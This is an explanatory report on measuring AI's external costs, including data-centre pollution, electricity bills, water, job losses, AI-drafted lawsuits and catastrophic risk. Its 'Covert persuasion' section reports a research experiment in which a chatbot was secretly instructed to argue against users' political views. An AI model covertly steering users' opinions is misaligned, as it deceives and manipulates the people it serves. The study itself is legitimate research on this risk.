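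For the fourth step, Muller values a ton of carbon dioxide at about $190 or about $50, both figures from the Biden administration. Such prices have long been disputed, partly over how much weight to give to harm in the distant future. Deaths from air pollution need a separate value.

### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount people are willing to pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled to one death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists estimate this value from surveys and from the extra wages people earn in dangerous jobs. The estimate does not measure what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

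Muller values each death at $10 million, formerly the preferred figure of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), regardless of the person's age or income. Halving that value would halve the estimated damage from air pollution. Counting years of life lost instead of deaths would also change the result, because many of the people who die from air pollution are old.

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), the agency said its earlier practice had often given the public "false precision". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that the EPA will still count the emissions a rule prevents and is considering other ways to value them.

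Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* replies that uncertainty has always been part of such analyses. That is the better argument, because an agency worried about false precision can publish a wider range. If it gives the cost of a pollution filter in dollars but the benefit only in tons of soot removed, readers can easily overlook the lives saved.

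### Adding up the damage

The last choice is whose harm to include, and the table includes everyone's. Particles from a power plant can drift across several states, and carbon dioxide affects the whole world for generations. An estimate for Ohio that counted only harm to its own residents would leave out most of the carbon damage.

| Damage from one TWh in Ohio | Carbon at $50 a ton | Carbon at $190 a ton |
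|---|---|---|
| 0.52 million tons of carbon dioxide | $26 million | $99 million |
| About three deaths from air pollution | $31 million | $31 million |
| Total | $57 million | $130 million |

The carbon price more than doubles the total, but the estimate also depends on how strongly deaths are linked to pollution. When Muller assumes a steeper link, the national total rises by $6.1 billion, making the air-pollution part about 2.3 times as large. Applying the same factor to Ohio raises the upper end of the range to about $171 million, three times the lower end. Ohio businesses pay about $116 million for a terawatt-hour, so the external cost could be anywhere from about half the price of the electricity to well above it.

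Muller's national range of $10 billion to $33 billion is also too narrow, because it comes from changing one assumption at a time. If data centres used 75% of their capacity and the steeper link to deaths were correct, the damage would be about $42 billion.

The result for Ohio can't be applied directly elsewhere. By Muller's figures, a megawatt-hour used by a data centre in Iowa does $41 of air-pollution damage, compared with $8 in Oregon, so a national average would be a poor basis for taxing a data centre in either state.

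### The estimate by Ren and colleagues

The best-known estimate of the health cost is by Han and colleagues, including Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside. They divide the country into 14 grid regions and calculate what share of each region's electricity goes to data centres. If the share is 5%, they subtract 5% from the emissions of every power plant in the region. They then use COBRA, an EPA model, to estimate how many deaths and illnesses this would prevent and their dollar value. They add the exhaust from backup generators, which they assume emit 10% of what their permits allow. In Virginia, the generators emitted about 7% of the permitted amount in 2023.

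Han and colleagues put the total for 2023 at $6.7 billion, or $47 per household, with a range of $5.0 billion to $8.3 billion. The total includes the cost of about 430 deaths. For 2028 they project $11.7 billion if data centres grow slowly and $20.9 billion if they grow fast. The 2023 figure is only 1.3% of the health cost of burning fuel in American power plants, factories and buildings. But the cost per household in the worst-affected county is about seven times the national average. Several of the worst-affected counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants help supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia.

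These figures cover all data centres, including those that stream films or store bank records, so they are not estimates of AI's health cost.

Muller criticises the study for using electricity data from 2023, which the industry's rapid growth has made outdated, and for using state totals instead of figures for individual data centres. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their emissions data are projections from a 2016 dataset and reflect regulations as of May 2018. If power plants have become cleaner than those projections assumed, the study's estimate of health costs is too high.

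The two studies also attribute different amounts of harm to the same amount of electricity. Han and colleagues' result works out at $38 million of health damage per terawatt-hour, while Muller's national average is $18 million. Part of the gap arises because Han and colleagues estimate more deaths per terawatt-hour, about 2.5 compared with Muller's 1.8. The rest comes from how the studies value the harm. Han and colleagues' total comes to $15 million per death, partly because it includes illnesses such as asthma. Muller leaves illness out, in part to avoid double-counting people who fall ill and then die.

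Regional averages can also miss severe local pollution. Some developers now install their own gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) describes how such turbines created an air-pollution hotspot that crossed a state border. Han and colleagues consider on-site power too limited to matter much nationally. That may be true of the total for 2023, but an indicator meant for years of use should track these turbines separately.

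Carbon figures can't be used to estimate health damage either, because the carbon emissions and the health damage from an extra unit of electricity are only weakly related across the 14 regions. Han and colleagues simulated moving computing work between one company's 13 American sites to minimise harm to health. The estimated health cost fell by 26%, from $393 million to $290 million, while carbon emissions fell by less than 1%.

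### Household bills in Ohio

Faivre and Cen report that the utility AEP Ohio told residential customers to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Working out how much of this increase is an external cost requires data on wholesale prices and on how regulators divide costs among customers.

PJM operates the electricity grid in Ohio, 12 other states and the District of Columbia. It holds auctions to set the price it pays power plants to be available in a future year. According to the State of New Jersey (2026), this price rose from $29 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $270 for 2025/26, and a temporary cap held it at $325 for 2028/29. PJM's independent market monitor told Utility Dive that data centres were responsible for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the latest auction.

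Much of the $6.3 billion is a transfer, through prices, from customers to the owners of existing plants, so it would be wrong to report the whole amount as an external cost. PJM (2026) notes that customers will pay less than the $16.4 billion at auction prices, because some have their own supply or long-term contracts.

Regulators' rules can also shift costs. In a rate case, a regulator decides how much revenue a utility may collect and divides that amount among groups of customers, often according to how much power they use at peak times. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) explains that a utility can recover the cost of underused equipment from its other customers in later rate cases. Suppose a utility builds a line costing $10 million a year for a data centre that has contracted for 100 megawatts. If the data centre uses and pays for only 50 megawatts, other customers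 have to cover the remaining $5 million, which is an external cost.

The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) addressed this problem in July 2025. *PUCO orders AEP Ohio to create data center specific tariff* (2025) says the settlement protects other customers from the cost of underused investments. New large data centres must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they contract for, for up to 12 years, according to the Ohio Consumers' Counsel (2026), the state's advocate for households. In the example, the data centre would pay $8.5 million and other customers $1.5 million.

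Once developers had to commit money, more than 30,000 megawatts of proposals shrank to 5,642 megawatts of signed agreements, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*. By comparison, WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court* puts customers' peak demand in recent years at 8,000 to 10,500 megawatts. The 24,000-megawatt drop does not measure the cost the tariff avoided, since the utility might never have built for all of the proposals. Critics say AEP Ohio's original projections were overstated.

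AEP Ohio's tariff exempts data centres under 25 megawatts and, for now, those that already had service or a contract. The utility has nearly 18,000 megawatts of data-centre agreements in total, about two thirds of which may be exempt. In *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025), the Ohio Manufacturers' Association objects that nobody showed the minimum payments were necessary, and cites its own expert's warning that the tariff could cost customers several billion dollars. The association represents large electricity users, but its demand for an analysis is fair, because without one nobody can say how much cost the old rules would have shifted.

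In August 2026 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio added another protection, described in *PUCO sets process to protect AEP Ohio customers* (2026). If a data centre returns to AEP Ohio's default service, the utility must buy power for it separately and charge it the full cost. Neither measure stops data centres from raising wholesale prices across PJM. The market monitor wants PJM to hold a separate auction for data centres that don't bring their own power plants.

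A model of Texas shows how an analyst could divide a rise in household electricity bills by cause. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) simulates 371 announced projects that would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In its main case, a household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours in a summer month pays $16.40 more. Wholesale prices account for $11.20, most of which is price-mediated, and grid reinforcement accounts for the other $5.20. If data centres did not have to share transmission costs, the household would pay $18.70 more, and the additional $2.30 would result entirely from the rules.

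Allowing new gas plants beside the data centres would cut the increase in the household's bill to $9.20. But it would also move exhaust closer to the data centres, so an indicator based only on bills could improve while people's health got worse.

*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that a 10% increase in a state's data-centre capacity reduced residential electricity prices by about 0.4% between 2015 and 2024. Prices can fall because new customers spread the grid's fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours. Companies may choose states where power is already cheap, so the researchers used the length of each state's highways in a 1947 federal plan to isolate differences in data-centre growth that electricity prices did not cause. This method works only if, after controlling for population and economic output, the highway plan affects prices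 solely through data centres. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, a research institute that utilities help to fund.

Their result is compatible with the recent rises in PJM because the data end in 2024, before the higher auction prices applied. Watten and colleagues also warn that supply shortages could reverse the effect. An indicator of household costs therefore needs to be able to show a benefit as well as a cost.

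### Water

The same five steps apply to water, but the value of a litre depends almost entirely on where it comes from. Suppose a data centre uses one terawatt-hour a year and evaporates one litre of water for every kilowatt-hour, or a million cubic metres. Beside a large river, this might harm nobody. In a dry valley where each cubic metre pumped from the ground costs nearby farmers $2 in lost crops, the damage would be $2 million. A national total in litres would count the two sites equally.

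The external cost also depends on when the data centre uses water. A million cubic metres a year is an average of 2.7 million litres a day, but the data centre might need three times as much on the hottest days, when its neighbours also use the most. Faivre and Cen cite accounts from communities where changes in water pressure interrupted supplies, and note that local taxpayers often pay for upgrades to the water system. That part of the external cost disappears if the data centre pays for the larger pumps and pipes it needs, but if the water company spreads the expense over everyone's bills, residents bear a shifted cost, as they do with an underused power line.

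Water and power also have to be measured together. A company can save water by using cooling equipment that evaporates less, but this often takes more electricity. It would then rank better on litres used, even though people downwind of the power plant would breathe more of its exhaust. A useful water indicator would record withdrawals by river basin or aquifer, give more weight to places where water is scarce, and include the water that power plants use.

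### The missing data

Even for electricity, nobody knows how much of the harm comes from AI. Muller uses the International Energy Agency's figure of 15% for AI's share of data-centre energy, which makes AI responsible for $3.7 billion of the $24.6 billion. If the true share were 30%, AI's cost would double. Among the other uses, cryptocurrency mining alone consumes a fifth of the electricity in Muller's data and causes a quarter of the damage. Better metering would not completely settle AI's share, because people would still have to decide what counts as AI. Faivre and Cen ask, for example, whether the electricity behind a search engine counts if its results later help to train a model.

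Muller compares the $3.7 billion in damage with AI's possible benefits. If AI raised American GDP by 0.5%, the damage would be about 2.4% of the gain. This suggests that pollution from electricity is a weak argument against using AI at all. The comparison doesn't weaken the case for charging data centres for the damage, since the people who breathe the pollution may receive little of the gain.

The choice between average and marginal emissions also remains open. Cote and Sun (2025), in *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids*, simulated a year of hourly operation on the western United States grid. Marginal emissions were low and steady in the hydropower-rich Pacific Northwest, often high in the coal-heavy states further inland, and rose and fell with solar output in the sunny south. Annual averages hide this variation. *Assessing the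 Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), which uses them, acknowledges that they also miss how a data centre's need for cooling changes with the weather.

Hourly marginal rates show which existing plant responds to a little more demand today, but a data centre that will run for decades also affects which plants companies build or close. Watten and colleagues point out that researchers still disagree about how to measure this. Average rates are adequate for sharing out responsibility for existing pollution, but deciding whether to build a new data centre requires an estimate of how the whole grid would change.

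Companies could fill some of the other gaps themselves. Han and colleagues say that technology companies' sustainability reports rarely cover the air pollutants that damage health, even though the companies' energy reporting already includes much of the information needed, such as each site's location, electricity use and on-site fuel. Reuel and colleagues found that model developers have been reporting less about environmental costs. Kneese and Strubell (2025), in *A Holistic Framework for Measuring and Reporting AI's Impacts*, call for clear standards. Official data also have gaps. Muller had to use 2021 figures for power plants' direct emissions of fine particles because nothing newer was available.

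Meta disclosed that training its Llama 3.1 models took 39.3 million hours of computing time on chips of a known type, which is enough for a rough estimate. From this, Han and colleagues estimate that training used about 30 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At the Ohio values in the table, using that much electricity would cause between $1.7 million and $3.9 million of damage. But Han and colleagues also find that the health cost of training the same model can differ tenfold between locations, so companies would need to disclose where they train their models as well as how much power they use.

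## External costs that are harder to estimate: jobs, information and catastrophic risk

For a terawatt-hour of electricity in Ohio, the five steps from activity to money value give a high estimate three times the low one. For most of AI's other external costs, the steps do not produce even a range. Faivre and Cen list eight harms that might qualify as external costs and explain why each is hard to measure. The last column below adds the first step at which estimating each harm becomes seriously difficult.

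| Possible external cost | Who bears it | Main measurement problem | Step where the trouble starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for electricity and water | Residents near data centres | Separating AI from other computing | Defining the activity |
| Replacement of workers | Workers and governments | Telling displacement from ordinary productivity growth | Counterfactual |
| Emissions and electronic waste | Ecosystems, neighbours, future users of resources | Harm varies with location, energy source and supply chain | Tracing the effect |
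| Misinformation and invented facts | Users, platforms, public institutions | Linking harm to particular outputs | Tracing the effect |
| Bias and discrimination | Protected groups | Observing individual cases and linking them to a system | Tracing the effect |
| Loss of privacy | People whose data companies collect | Valuing a harm that often stays hidden until someone misuses the data | Money value |
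| Cyberattacks | Victims and operators of infrastructure | Forecasting which abilities attackers will exploit | Tracing the effect |
| Catastrophic risk | Everyone, including future generations | Both the probability and the loss are speculative | Tracing the effect |

Adding up the eight rows would count some harms twice. Exhaust from a power plant belongs in both the first and third rows, and a cyberattack that shut down a national grid could go in either of the last two. Faivre and Cen also doubt that taxes are a suitable way to address privacy loss and discrimination, which they regard as violations of people's rights.

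### Lost jobs and lost taxes

If a translator earns less because clients can use AI, the loss comes through a change in price, so it is not an external cost. The arguments for an external cost concern the effects on everyone else.

The simplest case involves payroll tax. Suppose an employee costs a firm $60,000 a year, with $50,000 going to her and $10,000 to the government in tax. An AI system can do the same work for $55,000, so the firm switches and saves $5,000. If she doesn't find another job, the government loses $10,000. Even if she values her free time at the full $50,000 she used to take home, society is $5,000 worse off, because it spends $55,000 on the AI system to free $50,000 worth of her time. The firm switches only because her work is taxed and the software isn't.

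So the lost tax is an external cost, although half of it went to the firm and only half was wasted. But if she soon finds an equally good job, the government loses almost nothing and society gains $5,000 a year. Some revenue also comes back if the AI supplier pays tax on its profits. Estimating the cost therefore requires knowing how many people AI has displaced and how long they stay out of work. There is no reliable figure even for the number displaced, since the payroll studies' estimates for young workers shrink by half or more when researchers adjust for education.

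Faivre and Cen add that AI can reduce the value of the same skill in many occupations at once, which makes it harder for displaced workers to change occupations. They also see the unpaid use of creative work to train AI as a source of external cost. Part of that harm is ordinary competition, which works through prices. The rest is the loss of work that people may not create if they expect AI companies to use it for free, and nobody can count that work.

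### Whether layoffs hurt other firms

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that people who lose their jobs spend less, and that most of the money they would have spent would have gone to firms other than the one that laid them off.

In their model, several identical firms sell to the same market, and each decides what share of its workers to replace. Every replaced worker reduces the whole sector's sales by

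Lost sales = wage × share of income not recovered × share of income spent in the sector

In their illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage, displaced workers recover 30% of their income through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on the sector's products. At a wage of $100 a day, replacing one worker saves the firm $70 a day. The worker's income also falls by $70, which costs the sector $35 in sales. If there are ten firms, the one that replaced the worker loses only $3.50 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other $31.50.

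Each further job is harder to automate. Suppose the extra cost of automating a job rises steadily from zero for a firm's first worker to $100 for its last. Acting alone, each of ten firms will automate until this extra cost reaches $66.50, which is the $70 saved per worker minus the firm's $3.50 share of the lost sales. It will then have replaced 66.5% of its workers. If the ten firms could make a binding agreement, they would count the full $35 of lost sales and stop at 35%.

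| Number of firms | Workers replaced | Change in daily profit per original job | Workers' daily income per original job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | +$6.13 | $75.50 |
| 2 | 52.5% | +$4.59 | $63.25 |
| 10 | 66.5% | +$1.16 | $53.45 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | $51.00 |

With very many firms, each replaces 70% of its staff and earns no more than before. A firm gains nothing by automating less, because its rivals' layoffs would cut its sales anyway. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task can bring automation to the level firms would choose together. With ten firms, the tax would be $31.50. A universal basic income would help the people who lose their jobs but would not change firms' incentive to automate, and retraining would reduce the excess automation but not eliminate it.

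The natural objection is that these losses come through prices. In the basic version of the model, firms produce the same amount however much they automate, so weaker demand lowers only the price. At 70% automation each unit sells for $24.50 less, which the firms lose and the buyers keep. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas insist that the loss is not a transfer from workers to owners, and in their model both can lose. But they count only profits and wage income, not what buyers gain from the lower price. The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their income in the sector, though whatever they spend elsewhere supports jobs in other industries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the problem is smaller but remains when owners do spend in the sector, and that flexible wages delay it but don't remove it.

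The reply is mostly right about the lost sales. It would be weaker in a deep recession, when spending falls in every industry and cutting interest rates no longer revives it. In the example, the economy certainly loses the work of people who stay unemployed. If everyone found an equally good job, the lost sales and the tax would both be zero. If displaced workers recovered 90% of their income instead of 30%, the tax would fall from $31.50 to $4.50.

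The right tax depends heavily on one number that nobody has measured for AI. Tax records could show how much people earn in the years after a layoff, but they would not help measure the effect on beginners whom firms never hired, because beginners have no earlier wage to compare against.

### AI-written lawsuits

When a chatbot helps someone file a weak lawsuit, that person gets the document almost free, but the judge, court staff and opposing lawyers have to deal with it. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI-invented material, usually citations of cases that don't exist. Of these matters, 1,264 date from 2026. Someone has to check the citations, and the court may then need a hearing to decide on a penalty.

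Those are only the cases that somebody noticed. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* describes a search for the rest among complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, in four American state courts. The researchers needed text that AI had certainly helped to write, so they took filings with invented citations and combined them with a set of comparison documents. They then estimated what share of new complaints looked more like those filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT. In Santa Clara County, California, the share rose from almost nothing in 2022 to more than a third of the complaints examined in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar result for San Francisco and notes that neither figure includes debt-collection cases.

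The same researchers found that one AI detector could flag anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of standard wording, which gives a detector little evidence for telling AI text from human text. An official who published a commercial detector's output every quarter could get almost any number.

The trend is similar in federal courts. Shah and Levy, in *Pro Se Automation*, ran a detector on a random sample of 1,600 federal complaints from 2019 to 2026. The Decoder reports that the share flagged as AI-written was 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that nobody had tested the detector's published accuracy on legal text, that detectors wrongly flag people who write in a second language, and that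 paraphrasing can hide AI text almost completely.

False alarms are probably rare, because the detector flagged only one of 800 complaints from before 2023, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot. The sample provides no similar check on missed cases, so 18% is more likely to be too low than too high.

But a count of AI-written complaints doesn't measure their cost, because many of these people would have sued anyway, with a worse document or a paid lawyer. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026) provides some evidence on what would have happened without AI. From 2005 to 2022, the share of federal civil cases with a self-represented party, excluding prisoners, stayed between 9.5% and 12.1%. By 2025 it had reached 16.8%. The number of such cases grew by 86%, compared with 21% for cases in which everyone had a lawyer. The study uses prisoners' petitions as its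 comparison group, which makes sense because few prisoners can use a chatbot.

A break from a range that had held for 18 years is good evidence that something changed, but not every extra case was caused by AI. In Vermont, self-represented filings rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in the 2024 fiscal year. Nearly all the growth came from people asking a judge to make the immigration service act on their applications. The service's delays gave people a reason to file these petitions, though AI may have made them easy to write.

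Suppose an analyst settles all this and finds that AI brought a court 1,000 extra cases, each taking ten hours of staff and judges' time at $100 an hour, for a total of $1 million. Whether that is a net loss depends on the cases. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* reports that several courts complain of the extra checking, but also that the United States ranks 112th of 143 countries for affordable and accessible civil justice. If half of the 1,000 people had sound claims and couldn't afford a lawyer, part of the $1 million paid for hearings that courts exist to provide, and analysts have no agreed way to value a fair hearing in dollars. The hours courts spend on invented citations are a clearer measure of external cost, because nobody benefits from those citations.

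### Covert persuasion

Harm to public debate is even harder to trace, because people whose opinions have shifted slightly usually can't say what shifted them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, avoided this problem by running a large experiment. They built a chatbot and paid voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for a month to get them used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for eight weeks.

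One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, each person in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader three-question scale, the effect of the covert argument was just large enough to distinguish from chance.

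The covert chatbot had few chances to argue. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never came across the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to encourage it. But lack of exposure doesn't explain everything, because users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings saw its arguments more than twice as often as those who gave it few, and were no more persuaded. A passing mention may be too weak to persuade people. The covert chatbot wrote a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot.

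Users also noticed something. They rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased, and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

This is the best evidence so far on covert persuasion in ordinary use, and it should lower estimates that come from open conversations alone. It covers one issue and a deliberately restrained chatbot. A company that trained a model to persuade, rather than just changing its instructions, might have a larger effect. But Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects in a heated election.

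Turning the result into a cost requires several more numbers. Suppose a biased chatbot reaches 40 million supporters of one candidate in an election with 160 million voters, and moves one in a hundred of them to the other side. That is 400,000 votes, which changes the margin between the candidates by half a percentage point. This would decide a very close race but not one won by five points. The 95% interval around the 1-point estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so at the upper end the margin would change by almost two points. Even if all of these numbers were certain, there would be no agreed cost, because economists have no accepted price for the wrong candidate winning and voters would disagree about which candidate that was.

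Ordinary polling would not reveal the effect either, because a one-point change is within a typical poll's margin of error, and without a control group nobody could connect it to a chatbot. Auditors can measure the cause more easily. Velez and colleagues suggest repeatedly asking chatbots the same questions to see whether the answers become more political. They also want researchers to measure how often persuasive content reaches people, because a 21-point effect among people who have an open conversation matters little if few people have one. They cite an Anthropic analysis from late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, in which only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting.

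### The arithmetic of catastrophe

For a disaster that may never happen, analysts calculate an expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the damage. Muller's air-pollution estimates use a value of $10 million per statistical life. At that value, the deaths of all of the roughly 330 million people in the United States would be a loss of $3,300 trillion. The table multiplies this loss by several probabilities and compares the results with the $3.7 billion that Muller attributes to AI's electricity use in 2025. Each probability is for a single year, to match the electricity figure.

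| Yearly probability | Expected loss | Compared with AI's pollution damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $33 trillion | About 8,900 times as large |
| 0.001% | $33 billion | About 9 times as large |
| 0.000001% | $33 million | Less than a hundredth |

If the first row is right, there is no need to measure the other costs, because no plausible figure for pollution, courts or payroll tax would materially change the total, while if the third is right, catastrophe can be left out. The expected cost of catastrophe equals the other costs at a probability of about one in 900,000, and no method can establish whether the true probability is above or below that. Experience does little to settle this, because ten years without a catastrophe would have a 90% chance of happening if the yearly risk were 1%, and a 99.99% chance if it were 0.001%.

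A total that included this term would mostly track opinion. If the experts a statistical office consulted raised their estimate from 1% to 2%, the reported cost of AI would rise by $33 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year, even if nothing but their opinion had changed.

The $10 million figure is also less reliable here than for air pollution, because someone who pays $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death doesn't necessarily have $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 chance. That suggests the figure is too high for large risks. But it also leaves out everyone outside the United States and everyone not yet born, which makes it too low. Faivre and Cen point to fear, and whatever society does in response to it, as another cost that people bear even if no disaster comes. Surveys could measure the fear, but it might rise because a company had boasted about its model.

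### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Some economists have asked how much a government should spend to make a catastrophe less likely. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per head. Spread over two decades, that amount is about 5% of GDP a year. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

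The 5% is a rough calculation that doesn't account for how well the spending works, so Jones builds a model that does. In most of its scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile, even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) arrives at a much higher figure. Even if the probability of catastrophe is around 1%, at the bottom of the range among AI experts, an ideal planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk entirely. Jones, by contrast, allows for spending that only partly works. The higher figure also comes from a model whose main scenario has AI raising growth to 30% a year, and people would pay more to protect such a rich future.

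A break-even calculation shows how much depends on the programme's effectiveness, and can help people who disagree about the spending find which number they disagree about. One per cent of American GDP is roughly $300 billion a year, or $6 trillion over 20 years. By the arithmetic above, and ignoring interest, the spending is justified if it lowers the probability of catastrophe over that period by at least about 0.18 percentage points. If the total risk is 1%, the programme must remove nearly a fifth of it to break even. The programme could not break even if the risk were 0.001%, because eliminating that risk entirely would be worth only $33 billion.

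*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticizes this line of work, including Jones's, for assuming that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would harm people. It argues that economists should first ask what such an AI would gain by harming or helping people. This is a fair criticism of models that assume the danger, but it doesn't justify setting the probability of catastrophe at zero. An AI could have incentives either to harm people or to help them, and people could also cause a catastrophe by misusing an AI that does exactly what they want.

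A tax authority could not use any of these spending levels to set a charge for an AI company, because it would need to know how much one more model changes the risk. If a new model raised the probability from 1% to 1.001%, its external cost would be $33 billion, but if it helped defenders more than attackers, the cost could be negative.

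## Why no common measure of AI's external costs has been agreed

Even if researchers could estimate each of AI's external costs, including those to courts, jobs and elections, a statistical office would have no agreed rule for which of them to include in a single total. It would also have no accepted way to add deaths to lost privacy, and companies that benefit from a low total would hold much of the data.

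### Drawing the boundary

Even for AI's environmental footprint, which researchers can measure in physical quantities, there is no agreement on what to include. *Statactivism Up and Down the Stack* (Lenoir and Parker, 2025), which draws on interviews with nine experts who work on such estimates, cites a review of studies of computing's footprint. The review found that choices such as what counts as computing can change the result by several orders of magnitude.

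Forecasts of AI's effect on the climate can differ widely depending on what they count. In 2019 Microsoft and the consultancy PwC counted the savings AI could bring in farming, energy and transport, and predicted that it would cut world emissions by 4%. Schneider Electric, an energy technology company, tried to allow for people using more computing as it becomes more efficient, and projected that AI's energy demand could grow 2- to 13-fold from its 2025 level. Including the savings Microsoft counted could make AI's climate cost negative, which is impossible if only data centres are counted.

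Economists also disagree about which losses are external costs at all, such as higher electricity bills near data centres.

### Adding up different harms

Suppose a faulty facial recognition match sends an innocent man to prison for 14 years, roughly the average for proven wrongful convictions in the United States. *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023) collects the sums that states pay in such cases. He would receive about $715,000 at California's rate of $140 a day, about $256,000 at Missouri's rate of $50, and at most $25,000 in Wisconsin. An analyst could therefore use state law to defend dollar values for this harm that differ almost 30-fold.

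The philosophers Jenkins and Nericcio wanted to replace the usual ratings of "low", "medium" and "high" risk with numbers. Their list of 12 things that people need for a good life, adapted from the work of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, includes bodily health, freedom of association and play. To assess an AI system, an evaluator picks the items that matter in the system's field, finds a measure for each, and enters the results on a "Human Impact Scorecard".

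One invented example compares two facial recognition systems for a secure government building. It measures life expectancy in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which weight each year by the person's health, so ten years at 80% of full health count as eight.

| Measure | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 2.1 QALYs saved | 1.7 QALYs saved |
| People's own reports of feeling safe | +2.3 | +1.4 |
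| Discomfort over privacy | 7 out of 10 | 3 out of 10 |

Product A saves 0.4 more QALYs but causes four more points of discomfort. Leaving aside the feeling of safety, A is the better choice only if a point of discomfort matters less than a tenth of a healthy year. The scorecard doesn't include that exchange rate, and Jenkins and Nericcio treat combining the rows as outside their project. Their common format for reporting harms helps a buyer compare two products, but it doesn't convert the harms into a common unit.

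None of the obvious candidates for a common unit works. A measure based on willingness to pay gives more weight to rich people's priorities, because they can pay more than poor people to avoid the same harm. Quality-adjusted life years take no account of who receives the extra years, and can favour groups that already have better health care. Counting violations of rights requires first deciding which rights matter. Whatever the unit, evaluators are also tempted to measure what is easy, such as how many people use a social network, and leave out harder questions such as how isolated it makes them feel.

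### Who has the data, and who would publish it

Lenoir and Parker report that manufacturers disclose little about the components in the chips that train AI models. Some researchers therefore run their own experiments on computers at public universities, but the results don't always match energy use inside private companies.

When companies do publish figures, they can often choose the method. A location-based estimate of a data centre's emissions uses the electricity it consumes. A market-based estimate also counts green energy the company bought, which may come from somewhere else. According to one estimate that Lenoir and Parker cite, the market-based figure is about one-sixth of the location-based one. A company with location-based emissions of 600,000 tons of carbon dioxide might therefore report 100,000. At $190 a ton, the estimated damage would fall from $114 million to $19 million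 with no change in actual emissions.

A company that expected to pay a tax on the damage would argue for the lower estimate, and residents seeking compensation would argue for the higher one. The side that expects to lose can also ask for more precise research before anyone acts, which can delay a decision for years. Such requests are hard to refuse because the estimates often do need more research.

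Nobody has the job of settling these disputes. Britain's planned account of AI covers spending and output, and the OECD's monitor counts incidents. Neither puts a value on the total harm AI does to third parties.

### The precedent of air pollution

Economists have already added up one kind of external cost across a whole economy. In *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy*, Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus (2011) estimated the air pollution damage caused by each American industry in 2002. Their model covered about 10,000 sources and six pollutants. They calculated the total damage from all emissions, then added one ton of one pollutant at one source and recalculated the total. The difference was the marginal damage of that ton. They repeated this for every source and pollutant, multiplied the resulting 60,000 marginal damages by actual emissions, and added up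 the results by industry.

For example, if a power plant emits 10,000 tons of sulphur dioxide and one more ton would do $2,000 of harm, this method puts its damage at $20 million. Any pollution tax or permit cost it pays must be subtracted from that figure, because the plant's accounts already include it.

Muller and colleagues put the total at $184 billion. They compared each industry's damage with its value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. Coal-fired power plants did $53.4 billion of damage, or 2.2 times their value added. This ratio doesn't mean the country should have closed them all. Making the plants pay for the damage would reduce pollution and usually raise the price of their output, and both changes would lower the ratio, according to the American Economic Association's *Executive Summary* of the study.

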